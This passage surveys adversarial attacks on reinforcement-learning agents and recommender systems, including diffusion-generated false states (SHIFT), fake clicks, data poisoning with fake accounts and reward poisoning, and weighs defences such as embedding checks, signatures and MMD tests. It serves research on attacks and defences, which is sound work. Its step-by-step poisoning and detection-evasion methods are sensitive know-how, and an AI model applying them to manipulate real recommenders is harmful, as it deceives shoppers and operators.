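Here, a perturbation changes a state's meaning if the nearest real state is then a different one, such as the state for a conditioner instead of a shampoo. Sun and colleagues use approximations for images because nobody can list all the valid states. For a trained copy of PGPR, the operator could list the users, entities and links and find the nearest real state exactly.

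The definition is broader than the word "meaning" suggests. For example, two Pong frames with the ball one pixel apart are different valid states, even though the best move may be the same in both.

The argument about norms also carries over poorly to embeddings, because an embedding has no brightness range to cap the change. Suppose an attacker adds 40 to coordinate i of a state s. The squared distance from the altered state to any real state x is

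‖x − s‖² − 80(xᵢ − sᵢ) + 1,600.

A real state whose coordinate i is 0.1 higher than the true state's gains 8 on this measure. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two whole states is at most 16, so a gain of 8 can easily make another real state the nearest to the altered vector. A large perturbation can therefore change an embedding's meaning by this definition, though the altered vector would still be about 40 away from any real state.

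#### How SHIFT generates a state

Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from ordinary play to generate the next image from the last four images and actions. Training it does not require the victim's policy, but each game or simulator needs its own model. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, learns from the same kind of data. It reconstructs unusual images badly, so its error indicates how unrealistic an image is.

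The attacker then needs the victim's policy, its value function and the true state at every step. SHIFT generates a false state as follows:

1. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in five steps, guided by the recent history.
2. At each step, it shifts the image in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s̃)), where s is the true state and s̃ is the false one.
3. It then shifts the image to reduce the autoencoder's error, so that the result stays realistic.

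The quantity in step 2 would identify the worst donor for a swap. The value function scores the action in the true state, as in Schott and colleagues' attack on a simulated robot.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history. At the crosswalk, it removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. SHIFT-I uses the false history the agent has already seen, and can build up an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

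Neither SHIFT-O nor SHIFT-I meets all the conditions. SHIFT-O is imperfectly history-aligned, because a pedestrian who suddenly disappears does not quite fit the preceding images. SHIFT-I stays consistent with the history but drifts away from the truth, so a single look at a true state could expose it. Small norm-limited changes fit the history and stay close to the truth, but they do not change the meaning. Sun and colleagues call this a trilemma, because current attacks achieve at most two of changed meaning, history alignment and trajectory faithfulness. They do not prove that achieving all three is impossible.

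#### What SHIFT did

The tests covered four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. A smaller test used a second driving simulator, Highway. The table gives the average reward of agents protected by DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model to recover the true state. The attacks could alter every step.

| | No attack | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
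| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 240 | 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than 50% in various environments. Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, is a partial exception. WocaR-DQN, an agent trained against worst-case estimates, still scored 20.2 there under the most damaging version of SHIFT, about 59% of an undefended agent's normal score.

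When each could attack only a quarter of the steps, SHIFT-O reduced the protected agent's reward in Doom from 75.4 to 65.4, and SHIFT-I reduced it to −256.2. But SHIFT-I continues to show imaginary images between attacks, so the agent sees false states in far more than a quarter of the steps.

The comparison with older attacks used only Freeway and one protected agent, DP-DQN, which also relies on a diffusion model.

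| Attack | Reward | Steps on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotation changed the agent's action slightly more often than SHIFT-O but did less damage. Rotation ignores the policy, while SHIFT-O looks for low-value actions. This fits the idea that the specific change an attack makes matters separately from the type of change, although one game is weak evidence.

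Erasing or adding one car alters few pixels, and SHIFT-O changed images less than the weaker PGD attack by at least one common measure, structural similarity. On this scale, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O's images scored 0.9990 against the true images and PGD's scored 0.9972.

Sun and colleagues also report that a state generated from the history alone cannot mislead the agent into a poor action. In their tests on an undefended agent, stronger guidance from the value function changed its actions more often but made the images less realistic. This is the closest they come to comparing realistic states chosen to cause harm with realistic states that were not. Testing PGPR requires a slightly different comparison, because the unguided model generates a prediction of the true next image, whereas a random donor may be unrelated to the true state.

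Norm-limited attacks remain dangerous to undefended agents. In Pong, PGD with a limit of 1/255 lowered an undefended agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and the DMBP defence restored it to 20.8. A change can therefore do great harm without altering the meaning of the image. PGPR had no such defence in the founding experiments, so the strong results of the perturbation attacks there are consistent with Sun and colleagues' argument.

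SHIFT also escaped the detectors that Sun and colleagues tried. On Freeway, two tests for abnormal jumps between successive images caught every attack with a norm limit of 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. They also missed image rotation and two of the three attacks with a limit of 1/255. A separate detector for images made by diffusion models recognised 97.6% of ordinary generated images in Pong, but less than 4% of SHIFT's. That detector was trained on real images and ordinary generated ones, so one trained on examples of SHIFT might do better.

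### A fair comparison on recommenders

A fair experiment would test all four combinations of limit and choice on the same users and the same trained recommender, with changes of equal size. The l2 distance is the best measure of size for PGPR because, unlike the l1 and l∞ distances, it stays the same when all the embeddings rotate together.

For each state, the experimenter could draw a random donor, record its distance B from the true state, and then compare these changes:

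| | One random candidate | Worst of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by distance | A random direction of length B | 100 random directions of length B |
| Limited to realistic states | The random donor | 100 donors at a distance of about B |

The comparison needs the same search method for noise and donors. If the attacker had gradients for the noise but only trial and error for the donors, the comparison would again mix the effect of the limit with the effect of the search method. An extra condition could use a PGD attack with a total length of B to measure how much knowing the parameters helps the attacker.

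PGPR has no Q(s, a) that the attacker could use to find the worst candidate. Instead, the attacker could let the policy make its next move from each false state, complete the walk with true states, and compare the final rewards. The experimenter would then evaluate the attacks by NDCG on the held-out purchases, which the attacker must not use in the search.

The experiment should cover Beauty, Cellphones and Clothing, since Wang and colleagues tried the swap only on Beauty. It should also use several trained copies of PGPR for each dataset and measure every copy without an attack, to show how much the scores normally vary. Including at least one recommender that receives real or simulated clicks between steps would also help.

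Suppose random noise lowered NDCG by 4%, the worst noise by 30%, a random donor by 2% and the worst donor by 28%. The swap would then be weak almost entirely because its donor is chosen at random. If the worst donor lowered NDCG by only 3%, the swap would be weak because it is limited to realistic states. If random noise lowered NDCG a lot, much of the perturbation attacks' success would come from the size of the noise.

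Perturbation and counterfactual attacks cannot be compared for changes smaller than the distance from the true state to its nearest real neighbour. An attacker can still add noise that small, but no real state is close enough to substitute for the true one.

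## Attacks that work through clicks, profiles and training data

The attacks on PGPR's state require an insider or a break-in, so few people could carry them out. Sellers, competitors and ordinary shoppers can normally only click, buy, rate, open accounts and write product descriptions, and the shop's software then converts these actions into vectors.

The attacks on PGPR would also be useful mainly to a saboteur, because they make recommendations worse without favouring any product. An outsider is more likely to have a product to sell, so most of the attacks below are designed to get a chosen item, the target, recommended more often.

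Attackers who know everything about the model are still worth studying. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, assume perfect knowledge of the malware detector they attack, so that a defence cannot pass merely because its details are secret. This justifies giving an attacker PGPR's parameters, which could leak, but it does not justify letting the attacker modify the state.

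### Why a harmful vector may match no history

Pierazzi and colleagues separate the objects an attacker can change, such as Android apps, from the vectors a model computes from them. In a recommender, the objects are click histories. An attacker usually cannot work backwards from a vector to a history, because many vectors correspond to no history and several histories can give the same vector.

Suppose a recommender computes the state as the average of the embeddings of the clicked products, and the shop sells only a shampoo (0.6, 0.2), a conditioner (0.9, 0.1) and a hairbrush (0.1, −0.5). Every average lies in the triangle with these three points as its corners. If a gradient attack outputs the state (1.1, 0.4), no click history can produce it, because no product has a first coordinate above 0.9.

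The shopper's real clicks narrow the choice further. If she has made n real clicks with average m, and the attacker adds k fake ones with average x, the new state is

m + (k/(n + k))(x − m).

Two fake clicks after 20 real ones move the state one eleventh of the way towards x. To move it halfway, the attacker needs as many fake clicks as there are real ones.

A fake click also changes coordinates the attacker did not want to change. Suppose the shopper has clicked only on the shampoo, and the attacker wants to raise just the first coordinate. A fake click on the conditioner changes the state from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.15), so the second coordinate falls by 0.05. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. In malware, they arise because added code needs further code to run.

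Their two theorems state when a harmful vector implies a real attack. An attacker can fool a trained model with a real object only if some permitted vector fools it. Such a vector is enough if the attacker can produce every permitted vector. That is roughly true of someone who edits the pixels of an image, but far from true of someone who adds clicks.

A fake click could in principle do more harm to PGPR than the direct edits to its state did. The gradient attacks that made those edits took a single step within a fixed limit, so they may have missed the worst state vector that clicks can produce. The theorems do not cover poisoning, because poisoning changes the model itself.

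In PGPR, a fake purchase would not change the shopper's embedding until the operator next trained the embeddings. If the operator updated only the graph, the purchase would link the shopper to the product and give the agent a new possible first hop. An outsider's immediate influence would therefore come from changing the agent's available moves, whereas the state attacks change how the policy chooses among the existing moves.

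### Fake clicks in a real user's history

In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) attack recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier items. The attacker has neither the recommender's parameters nor any training data, but can submit item histories and receive the 100 top-ranked items for each.

The attacker needs malware that acts in the user's name to place the fake clicks. Yue and colleagues do not write such malware themselves. They cite earlier work that added fake views to users' logs on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search through cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site.

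The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker submits one random item, picks the next item from the list that comes back, adds it to the history and repeats. The resulting 5,000 histories and their lists serve to train a copy of the recommender.
2. The attacker adds the target to the end of the user's real history and uses the copy to compute a gradient for the target's embedding.
3. A targeted FGSM step moves this embedding in the direction that makes the copy favour the target.
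4. The attacker finds the ten real items whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the result, tries each in the copy, and keeps the one that ranks the target highest. This item becomes the fake click.

Step 4 rounds vectors that match no real item to real items, and trying ten candidates reduces the risk that rounding destroys the effect. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for each further fake click. The fake clicks may include the target, but not twice in a row.

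The table shows the NDCG of moderately popular target items before and after the attack. A value of 1 means the target ranks first for every user. MovieLens-1M contains film ratings, and Steam covers video games. NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec are the recommenders under attack.

| | Average history | Fake clicks | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 166 items | 10 | 0.037 → 0.902 | 0.034 → 0.876 | 0.036 → 0.901 |
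| Steam | 13 items | 2 | 0.012 → 0.341 | 0.012 → 0.585 | 0.009 → 0.152 |
| Amazon Beauty | 9 items | 2 | 0.023 → 0.106 | 0.030 → 0.556 | 0.027 → 0.105 |

Ten fake clicks after 166 real ones would move a plain average of all the clicks only 6% of the way towards the fakes. The near-total success on MovieLens suggests that these recommenders give the latest clicks much more weight. But Yue and colleagues ranked the target against only 100 randomly drawn items, and it would probably rank lower against the full catalogue of 3,416. Some of the effect must also come from fake clicks on the target itself. Using the gradient to choose the other clicks still helped, since the attack beat one that alternated the target with random items.

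Unpopular targets were harder to promote. Among the least popular fifth of Beauty items, NDCG under NARM went from 0.002 to 0.001.

Attacks are weaker when computed on a copy of the recommender, and how much weaker depends on the data. For NARM on MovieLens, the attack computed on the copy was 94.8% as effective as one computed on the victim itself. That figure fell to 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty, where sparse data made the recommenders harder to copy.

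Yue and colleagues also used the copy to poison the training data with fake accounts, equal in number to about 1% of real users. On MovieLens, this raised the NDCG of middling targets under SASRec only from 0.034 to 0.067. On Beauty, it sometimes worked better than fake clicks. Under NARM, for example, poisoning raised the NDCG to 0.217, compared with 0.106 for fake clicks. The comparison is rough because the poisoning promoted groups of targets instead of single items.

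### Altered histories in the training data

*Potent but Stealthy* also calls its attack, CREAT, profile pollution, but it measures success only after retraining the recommender on the altered histories, so CREAT is a training-time attack that uses real accounts instead of fake ones. The attacker must be able to rewrite past interactions in some of those accounts, and must either have a copy of the model or know its architecture and loss function.

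A neural network called a masker chooses which items in a history to replace with the target, up to a fixed number. It learns by reinforcement learning from three rewards:

- The directionality reward grows with the distance between the target's embedding and those of the parts of the history before and after it. A target placed among unlike items teaches the recommender to expect it in many contexts.
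- The diversity reward grows as the stretches of history around the inserted targets become less like one another.
- The consistency reward falls as the altered history moves away from the original, both as a whole and in short runs of items. This is the reward for stealth.

The masker first learns from the directionality and diversity rewards alone. Training then adds a stealth constraint, with a penalty that grows when the changes become too conspicuous. As printed, the constraint caps the consistency reward, which would favour conspicuous changes. The limit should presumably apply to the distance from the original history instead.

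On Beauty, CREAT raised the share of users with the target item in their top ten from 0% to 26.0% for BERT4Rec, while the best competing attack reached 1.1%. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, CREAT raised the share from 1.7% to 14.3%, while the best competitor reached 10.7%. The paper claims a lead of over 20% on every measure, but its results for MovieLens-20M contradict this. For BERT4Rec on that dataset, CREAT reached 26.3%, and an attack that mixes the target item with popular items reached 24.3%.

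The consistency reward, which is meant to keep the attack stealthy, also weakens it. In a separate test with NARM, removing this reward raised the hit ratio from 1.57% to 2.71% on MovieLens-1M and from 56.3% to 62.9% on Beauty. The complete attack's hit ratios in this test differ greatly from those in the main results (14.3% and 15.0%), so only the direction of the change is informative.

### Counterfactual explanations as a source of poison

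In *The Dark Side of Explanations*, the counterfactual is an explanation that the shop gives out. It is the smallest set of past interactions whose removal would have dropped an item from the user's list. For example, a shopper might learn that she would not have seen the conditioner if she had not bought the shampoo. The attack, H-CARS, uses these explanations to design fake accounts, without swapping one state for another.

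The attacker can't see the model, but can see part of the real interaction data and request recommendations and explanations from the system. Each explanation gives the attacker an extra example for training a copy of the model. For instance, an explanation might show that a user's full purchase history leads to a recommendation for conditioner, but the same history without shampoo does not. The copy treats a recommendation as a logical rule, such as "if the user bought A and B, recommend X", and the explanations show which purchases the rule depends on. In a test on film ratings, a copy trained with explanations was more precise than one trained without them.

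H-CARS then computes a change to the target's embedding that would make the copy recommend the target. It generates fake users whose histories should push the embedding in that direction when the operator next trains the model. An outsider can thus change an embedding without write access, though only indirectly and after a delay.

The effect was small. The experiment promoted five target items on a film dataset with 943 users. With about 47 fake accounts (5% of users) and a neural recommender called NCF as the victim, 0.91% of users, or about nine people, had at least one target in their top ten. The best competing attack reached 0.86%, or about eight people. On a Yelp dataset with 31,668 users, the same proportion of fake accounts came to almost 1,600, and they reached about 240 users. The explanations improved the copy, but based on these scores an attacker has little reason to collect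 them.

### Attacks with fewer fake accounts

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, and aims to succeed with 0.05%. On a platform with a million users, an attacker would then have to keep 500 fake accounts undetected instead of 10,000.

The attacker does not know the model but has part of its training data and uses it to train a substitute. Suppose the target is an obscure hair oil. The attacker looks for a trigger, an item that is easier to promote to the same shoppers, such as a shampoo. To find it, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate and picks the one whose promotion loss falls most. Fake users then interact with both the shampoo and the oil, so the recommender learns to associate the two, and the oil rises in the recommendations along with the shampoo.

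On Amazon book data, with fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the target item appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of users of WRMF, a recommender based on matrix factorisation. That share fell to 0.38% when fake accounts equalled 0.05% of users. The closest competing attack didn't get the target into any user's top 20 in either case.

Mao and colleagues point out that an attack that needs fewer accounts still carries the cost of registering them and the risk of bot detection. If every fake user buys the same pair of products, that pattern may reveal the attack, so they also tested a version in which only some fake profiles include both products.

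Sellers who can edit their own listings may not need fake user accounts. *Poison-RAG* changes the tags and descriptions of films in a recommender that retrieves this text for a language model. Tags tailored to each film worked better than using the same tags across the dataset.

### Poisoning a recommender that learns by reinforcement

PARL, an attack published in 2024, targets recommenders trained by deep reinforcement learning. The attacker adds fake users with carefully chosen interaction records. Because a record either contains an item or does not, choosing the records is an integer programming problem, and the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient in small steps.

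PARL tries to raise the target's rank without changing the ranks of other items, so that the operator has less to notice. It also reorders the items in each fake history to resemble the order in real users' histories. In tests on three real datasets, PARL promoted its targets and avoided detection better than earlier attacks.

Future rewards offer another possible way to poison such a recommender, which none of these studies tests. In the earlier example, the hair oil had a value of 0.3 and the hairbrush 1.1. Suppose fake shoppers click on the oil and then, instead of leaving, always buy something for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a share f of fake visits among those in which the shop shows the oil, the oil's value becomes

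0.3 + 0.9f.

The oil overtakes the brush only if f exceeds 89%. If the oil had trailed by 0.045, just over 5% fake visits would have been enough. The attacker would do best to target items that are already close to being shown.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) analyses false rewards more generally. The attacker chooses a policy for the learner to adopt and subtracts an amount Δ from the reward whenever the learner takes an action other than the one that policy would take. For continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance between the two actions. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm.

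The attack changes the rewards less as it succeeds, because it penalises the learner only for departing from the actions the attacker wants. Suppose training lasts T steps and, except with probability p, a competent learner departs from the best actions in the altered environment in an average share δ of those steps. Xu and Singh prove that the total change to the rewards is at most (δ + p)TΔ on average. For 100,000 steps, Δ = 1 and δ + p = 0.05, this bound is 5,000, one twentieth of the total change needed to penalise every step.

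Xu and Singh cite recommenders as an example of systems that learn from human feedback, but they tested the attack on control tasks such as a simulated running robot. Their attacker sees every state, action and reward during training and can change any reward before the learner receives it. A shopper sees only her own recommendations and controls only her own responses, so the bound does not apply to her. Fake shoppers would need to supply a large share of the feedback in the states they want to influence.

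### Reinforcement learning as the attacker's tool

The phrase "reinforcement learning attack" can mean an attack on a recommender trained by reinforcement learning or an attack that uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits the task of building a fake history, whatever kind of recommender is under attack, because the task is a sequence of choices whose result becomes clear only at the end.

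LOKI, from *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), trains an agent to generate fake user behaviour. The agent needs far more feedback than a platform would normally allow, so it gets its rewards from a local simulation of the recommender. Yue and colleagues object that LOKI assumes access to all the interaction data used in training, and that it requires too much computation for deep networks.

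The attack in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* uses an agent to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. The agent picks the items in each fake profile one by one and chooses the profile's gender. At intervals, the attacker retrains a copy of the recommender on the fake data. The reward is the gap between men's and women's average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The attacker does not know the real model but can see all or part of its training data. The attack outperformed competing methods, including against recommenders trained for fairness.

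| Attack | What the attacker changes | Recommenders under attack | Who uses reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Fake accounts | Trained by deep reinforcement learning | The operator |
| CREAT | Real users' histories | NARM, BERT4Rec | The attacker |
| LOKI | Fake user behaviour | Next-item recommenders | The attacker |
| Fairness attack | Fake accounts with a stated gender | Models with and without fairness training | The attacker |
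| H-CARS | Fake accounts | NCF, RCF | Neither |
| IndirectAD | Fake accounts | WRMF, ItemAE, Mult-VAE | Neither |

Using reinforcement learning does not guarantee a stronger attack either. Yue and colleagues' gradient-based method of choosing fake clicks beat a simple Q-learning attacker on all three datasets they tested.

### What carries over to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

Attackers can use malware, fake accounts and misleading product descriptions to gain access however the recommender was trained. Copying the recommender should also be possible in principle, but a policy that picks items at random according to their probabilities may return different lists for the same history, so the attacker might need more queries. In PGPR, the recommendations depend on stored purchases, so an attacker would need an account to hold an invented history.

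Fake clicks at test time probably also work against recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, at least those that compute the state from recent clicks. After training, the recommender is a fixed function from histories to recommendations, and the gradient method works the same way however that function was trained. The size of the effect is less certain, because Yue and colleagues measured only one list after the fake clicks, while an interactive recommender continues to respond. If the shopper ignores the hair oil that the attacker has promoted, the next state includes that refusal and the policy may recover. It may also keep making poor recommendations because the fake clicks have led it into states that were rare in training.

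Poisoning results transfer less well. A next-item recommender learns to predict every click in its data, including clicks on items it never recommended. A recommender that learns only from responses to its own recommendations cannot assign reward to a target item it has not yet shown, so fake users first have to get it to show them the target. The published hit ratios for CREAT, H-CARS and IndirectAD are therefore weak evidence about attacks on such a recommender, and PARL is more relevant.

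PGPR is an exception because it learns its embeddings from the purchase data before reinforcement learning begins. If poisoning shifted the target's embedding, as H-CARS is meant to do, it would change the policy's input states, its training rewards and the scores that rank the final items. Editing only the state leaves those scores unchanged. Poisoning could therefore damage PGPR in a way that neither of the founding attacks can, but none of these studies tested this.

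## Why altered embeddings are hard to recognise

Both founding papers treat the form of the state as an advantage for the attacker. Cao and colleagues argue that people can hardly tell what an embedding's true value should be, and Wang and colleagues add that a recommender has too many user and item vectors for anyone to find the abnormal ones. These are mostly problems for a person inspecting the vectors, and software can avoid most of them by comparing the vectors with the operator's own records.

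### Judging a vector by itself

An engineer can see that an age of 240 in a loan application is wrong, but can't judge a value of 0.31 in coordinate 37 of a shopper's state the same way, because the coordinate has no obvious meaning. A program can still detect unusual values by recording the normal range of each coordinate and raising an alarm when a state falls outside it. The lack of meaning is a bigger problem after the alarm, when the engineer wants to know what the attacker was trying to achieve.

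An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the change small because a person may look at the picture. Nobody looks at a state vector, so Cao and colleagues allow a large δ, arguing that checking embeddings by hand would take an enormous amount of work. But software can detect large changes most easily. If every embedding had length 1, a PGPR state would have length 2, and the l∞ attack at ε = 0.5 would make it at least four times as long. Whatever the real scale, an attacker who wants to avoid detection by a range check has to keep the change within normal variation, which removes much of the freedom of having no human observer.

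The number of vectors makes them hard for people to check. With the published search settings for Beauty, PGPR's policy processes up to 1 + 25 + 125 = 151 states per user, or about 3.4 million for all 22,363 users. Software can check them all, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a test wrongly flags one genuine state in a hundred and an attacker alters one state in ten thousand, the operator gets about 34,000 false alarms and at most 340 true ones.

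Changing tastes also make altered embeddings harder to recognise. Interactive recommenders are designed to follow such changes, so a difference between yesterday's state and today's does not prove an attack. But a recommender learns about tastes only through events such as clicks. Suppose it computes the state as the average of 20 click embeddings, none longer than 1. One more click can move the average by at most 2/21, or about 0.095, so a larger jump after a single click cannot come from a change of taste. In PGPR, a shopper's embedding stays the same until the operator next trains the embeddings, so a change of taste cannot explain any difference before then. Changing tastes therefore mainly hide attacks that use fake clicks, because these move the state exactly as real clicks would.

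An altered state is hardest to recognise when it is made of real parts, because every number may lie in its normal range and every embedding may belong to a real product. Swapping only some of the parts can still leave traces, such as a PGPR state that describes no real link in the graph. But if the attacker replaces the whole state with another genuine one, no test of the vector alone can detect the change.

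Even a large batch of such states may be impossible to detect, as an example from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows. Suppose an attacker records 250,000 genuine states and replays 500 of them, picked at random with replacement. There is about a 61% chance that no state is picked twice. (The paper gives a lower bound of 63%, which is slightly too high for batches of this size.) In that case, no statistical test can distinguish the 500 replayed states from 500 new ones unless it also considers which shopper each state is supposed to describe.

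### Comparing a state with the operator's records

An operator still holds the data from which its software built a vector, so it does not have to judge the vector in isolation. Recommenders keep their embeddings in tables. *A GPU-specialized Inference Parameter Server for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Models* (2022) describes such a table as a set of key-vector pairs in which the recommender looks up the keys it needs.

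For PGPR, the operator could split the 400 numbers into four blocks and check whether each block occurs in the embedding table. A lookup copies numbers exactly, so even a difference in the last digit is suspicious. FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool almost never produce a stored vector, so this check would catch them however small the change.

A swap of whole embeddings would pass a check that each vector is in the table, because every replacement is stored there under some key. The operator then has to check that the keys are right. It knows which shopper it is serving and can work out the agent's position from a log of its moves, so it can look up the four expected vectors and compare them with the state. If a recommender computes the state from clicks, the operator can recompute it from the click log.

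| What the attacker changes | Are all the vectors in the table? | Does the state match the log? |
|---|---|---|
| The state, by a gradient step | Almost never | No |
| The state, by swapping some coordinates | Almost never | No |
| The state, by swapping whole embeddings | Yes | No |
| The shopper's history, by fake clicks | Yes | Yes, because the log includes the fake clicks |
| The training data, by fake accounts | Yes | Yes |
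| The table itself | Yes, unless the operator has a clean copy | Yes, unless the operator has a clean copy |

Neither founding paper discusses checking embeddings against known values. Wang and colleagues prefer to detect attacks from recommendations because a detector that used states would have to model the shifts that different attacks cause. A statistical detector would need to do this, but a comparison with known values does not require a model of any attack.

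The check is harder to run in a large system than in PGPR. *Monolith* (2022) describes a production recommender with around 1,000 embedding tables, whose online training updates the parameters in use at intervals of minutes. The operator would therefore need to compare each state with the version of the tables in use at the time. In one of the paper's baselines, a vector was the sum of two entries from smaller tables. Neither table contained the sum, so searching for it would raise a false alarm. The operator would have to repeat the addition to check the vector.

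Rounding causes a further problem when the state is the output of a neural network. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which deals with stored vectors in text retrieval, finds that an exact comparison works only if the computation gives the same bits on both machines. Otherwise the operator must allow a tolerance, and an attacker can hide a change within it. Recomputing the vectors also takes time. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, needed 72.9 seconds for 1,745 passages, or about 42 milliseconds each.

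If the operator recomputes every state and uses only its own result, an altered vector has no effect. But then nobody learns that an intruder can write to the system. *Signed but Steerable* notes the same drawback for silent replacement. It is better to compare the two vectors first and record any difference.

Checking only whether a vector has changed since the software produced it takes less computation. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes this for language-model servers, which store blocks of intermediate results for reuse. The server computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and stores it with each finished block. Whenever the server reuses a block, it computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, it discards the block and recalculates the contents. A recommender could protect cached states in the same way.

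A hash does not protect a state from an intruder who can rewrite both. A digital signature is safer because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) reports that any change to an embedding after signing breaks the signature. Wanger also tested statistical detectors, including against an attacker who adapts to them, and concluded that they are useful as a first filter but not as the main protection. According to Wanger, who works for the company ThirdKey, major vector-store products do not appear to check embedding integrity by default.

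A signature would have to cover the whole state, the user and the time. If each embedding were signed separately, an attacker could still swap in the razor's vector, since it has a valid signature too. Without the time, the attacker could replay one of the shopper's old states.

Control engineers call this problem a replay attack, in which an intruder records normal sensor readings and plays them back later. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) describes one countermeasure, a watermark, which is a signal that the controller adds to its commands and the attacker cannot detect. The signal affects genuine readings but not old recordings. A shop whose states include the products on display could do something similar by adding a random product to a list of recommendations and checking that the next state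 records it.

All these checks depend on records that the attacker has not altered. They work well against someone who intercepts the link between two servers, but less well against an insider who can also edit the log or switch off the comparison.

### How far the attacks shift the recommendations

Cao and Wang and their colleagues measured how much each attack changed the recommendations as a group. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues define as

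MMD(p, q) = the largest value of E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] over all functions f in a set F.

Here x comes from distribution p and y from distribution q. If the two distributions are the same, every function has the same average on both, so the MMD is 0. For the usual choice of F, nobody has to search through the functions, because

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x′ and y′ are further independent draws. The kernel k measures how similar two points are. Both founding papers use a radial basis function, which is normally 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. (Their printed formula takes the largest value over kernels instead of functions, which is presumably a slip.)

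Suppose half of a shop's customers want shampoo, half want conditioner, and the shop recommends accordingly. If an attack makes the shop recommend only razors, and different products have similarity 0, then MMD² = 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 1.5. If the attack instead recommends conditioner to everyone who wants shampoo and shampoo to everyone who wants conditioner, every customer gets the wrong recommendation, but the MMD is 0 because each product still makes up half the recommendations.

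For Beauty, the researchers compared the embeddings of the last entity on each path, which represents the recommended item. Each value is an average over 40 batches of 500 samples each.

| Recommendations | MMD from the original | MMD from the l1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.620 |
| l1 | 0.604 | 0.010 |
| l∞ | 0.570 | 0.011 |
| JSMA | 0.412 | 0.034 |
| Counterfactual | 0.232 | 0.273 |
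| DeepFool | 0.177 | 0.458 |
| l2 | 0.016 | 0.573 |

Two different samples of the original recommendations have an MMD of 0.121 from each other. DeepFool raises the MMD by only 0.056 and the counterfactual attack by 0.111, so both stay close to the value for unattacked recommendations.

But 0.121 is a poor measure of sampling noise. Two samples of the l1 recommendations differ by only 0.010, perhaps because the attack concentrates them on fewer items. The l2 recommendations are closer to the original ones than two samples of the original ones are to each other, which is harder to explain. The programs may have drawn the same users for one comparison and different users for the other.

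Gretton and colleagues' theory gives an independent estimate of the noise. For a kernel that never exceeds 1 and two samples of 500 from the same distribution, the MMD should average at most √(2/500), or about 0.06. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would set its threshold at

√(2/500) × (1 + √(2 ln 20)) ≈ 0.22.

By this standard, a single batch with DeepFool's value would pass as normal, and one with the counterfactual attack's value would narrowly fail. An average of 40 independent batches varies less, so the same reasoning gives a lower threshold of about 0.09. Both attacks exceed that threshold, but so does comparing the original recommendations with themselves.

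The published values may also be squared distances. MMD is a distance, so the MMD between the original and l1 recommendations cannot exceed the sum of the MMDs from original to JSMA and from JSMA to l1. But the published value for the first is 0.604, and the other two add up to only 0.412 + 0.034 = 0.446. The square roots of the values do satisfy this rule, though a kernel whose width changed between comparisons could also explain the discrepancy. If the values are squares, sampling noise should average at most 0.004, which makes the 0.121 even stranger.

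A permutation test would avoid most of this guesswork. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that permutation can estimate the critical value from the data. The tester pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into two groups many times, and computes the MMD between the groups each time. If the MMD between the original samples is higher than 95% of these values, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Neither founding paper reports such a test, so it is unclear whether the shifts under DeepFool and the counterfactual attack are more than chance variation.

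Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacked distributions lie close to one another regardless of the type of attack. That is true of l1, l∞ and JSMA, but false for the other three. The l2 and DeepFool recommendations are much closer to the original ones than to those under l1, and the counterfactual ones are roughly as far from both. The table therefore gives little reason to expect that a detector trained on l1 will recognise these three. (In practice, the trained detector did recognise most DeepFool and counterfactual paths, but it read whole paths and not only their last entities.)

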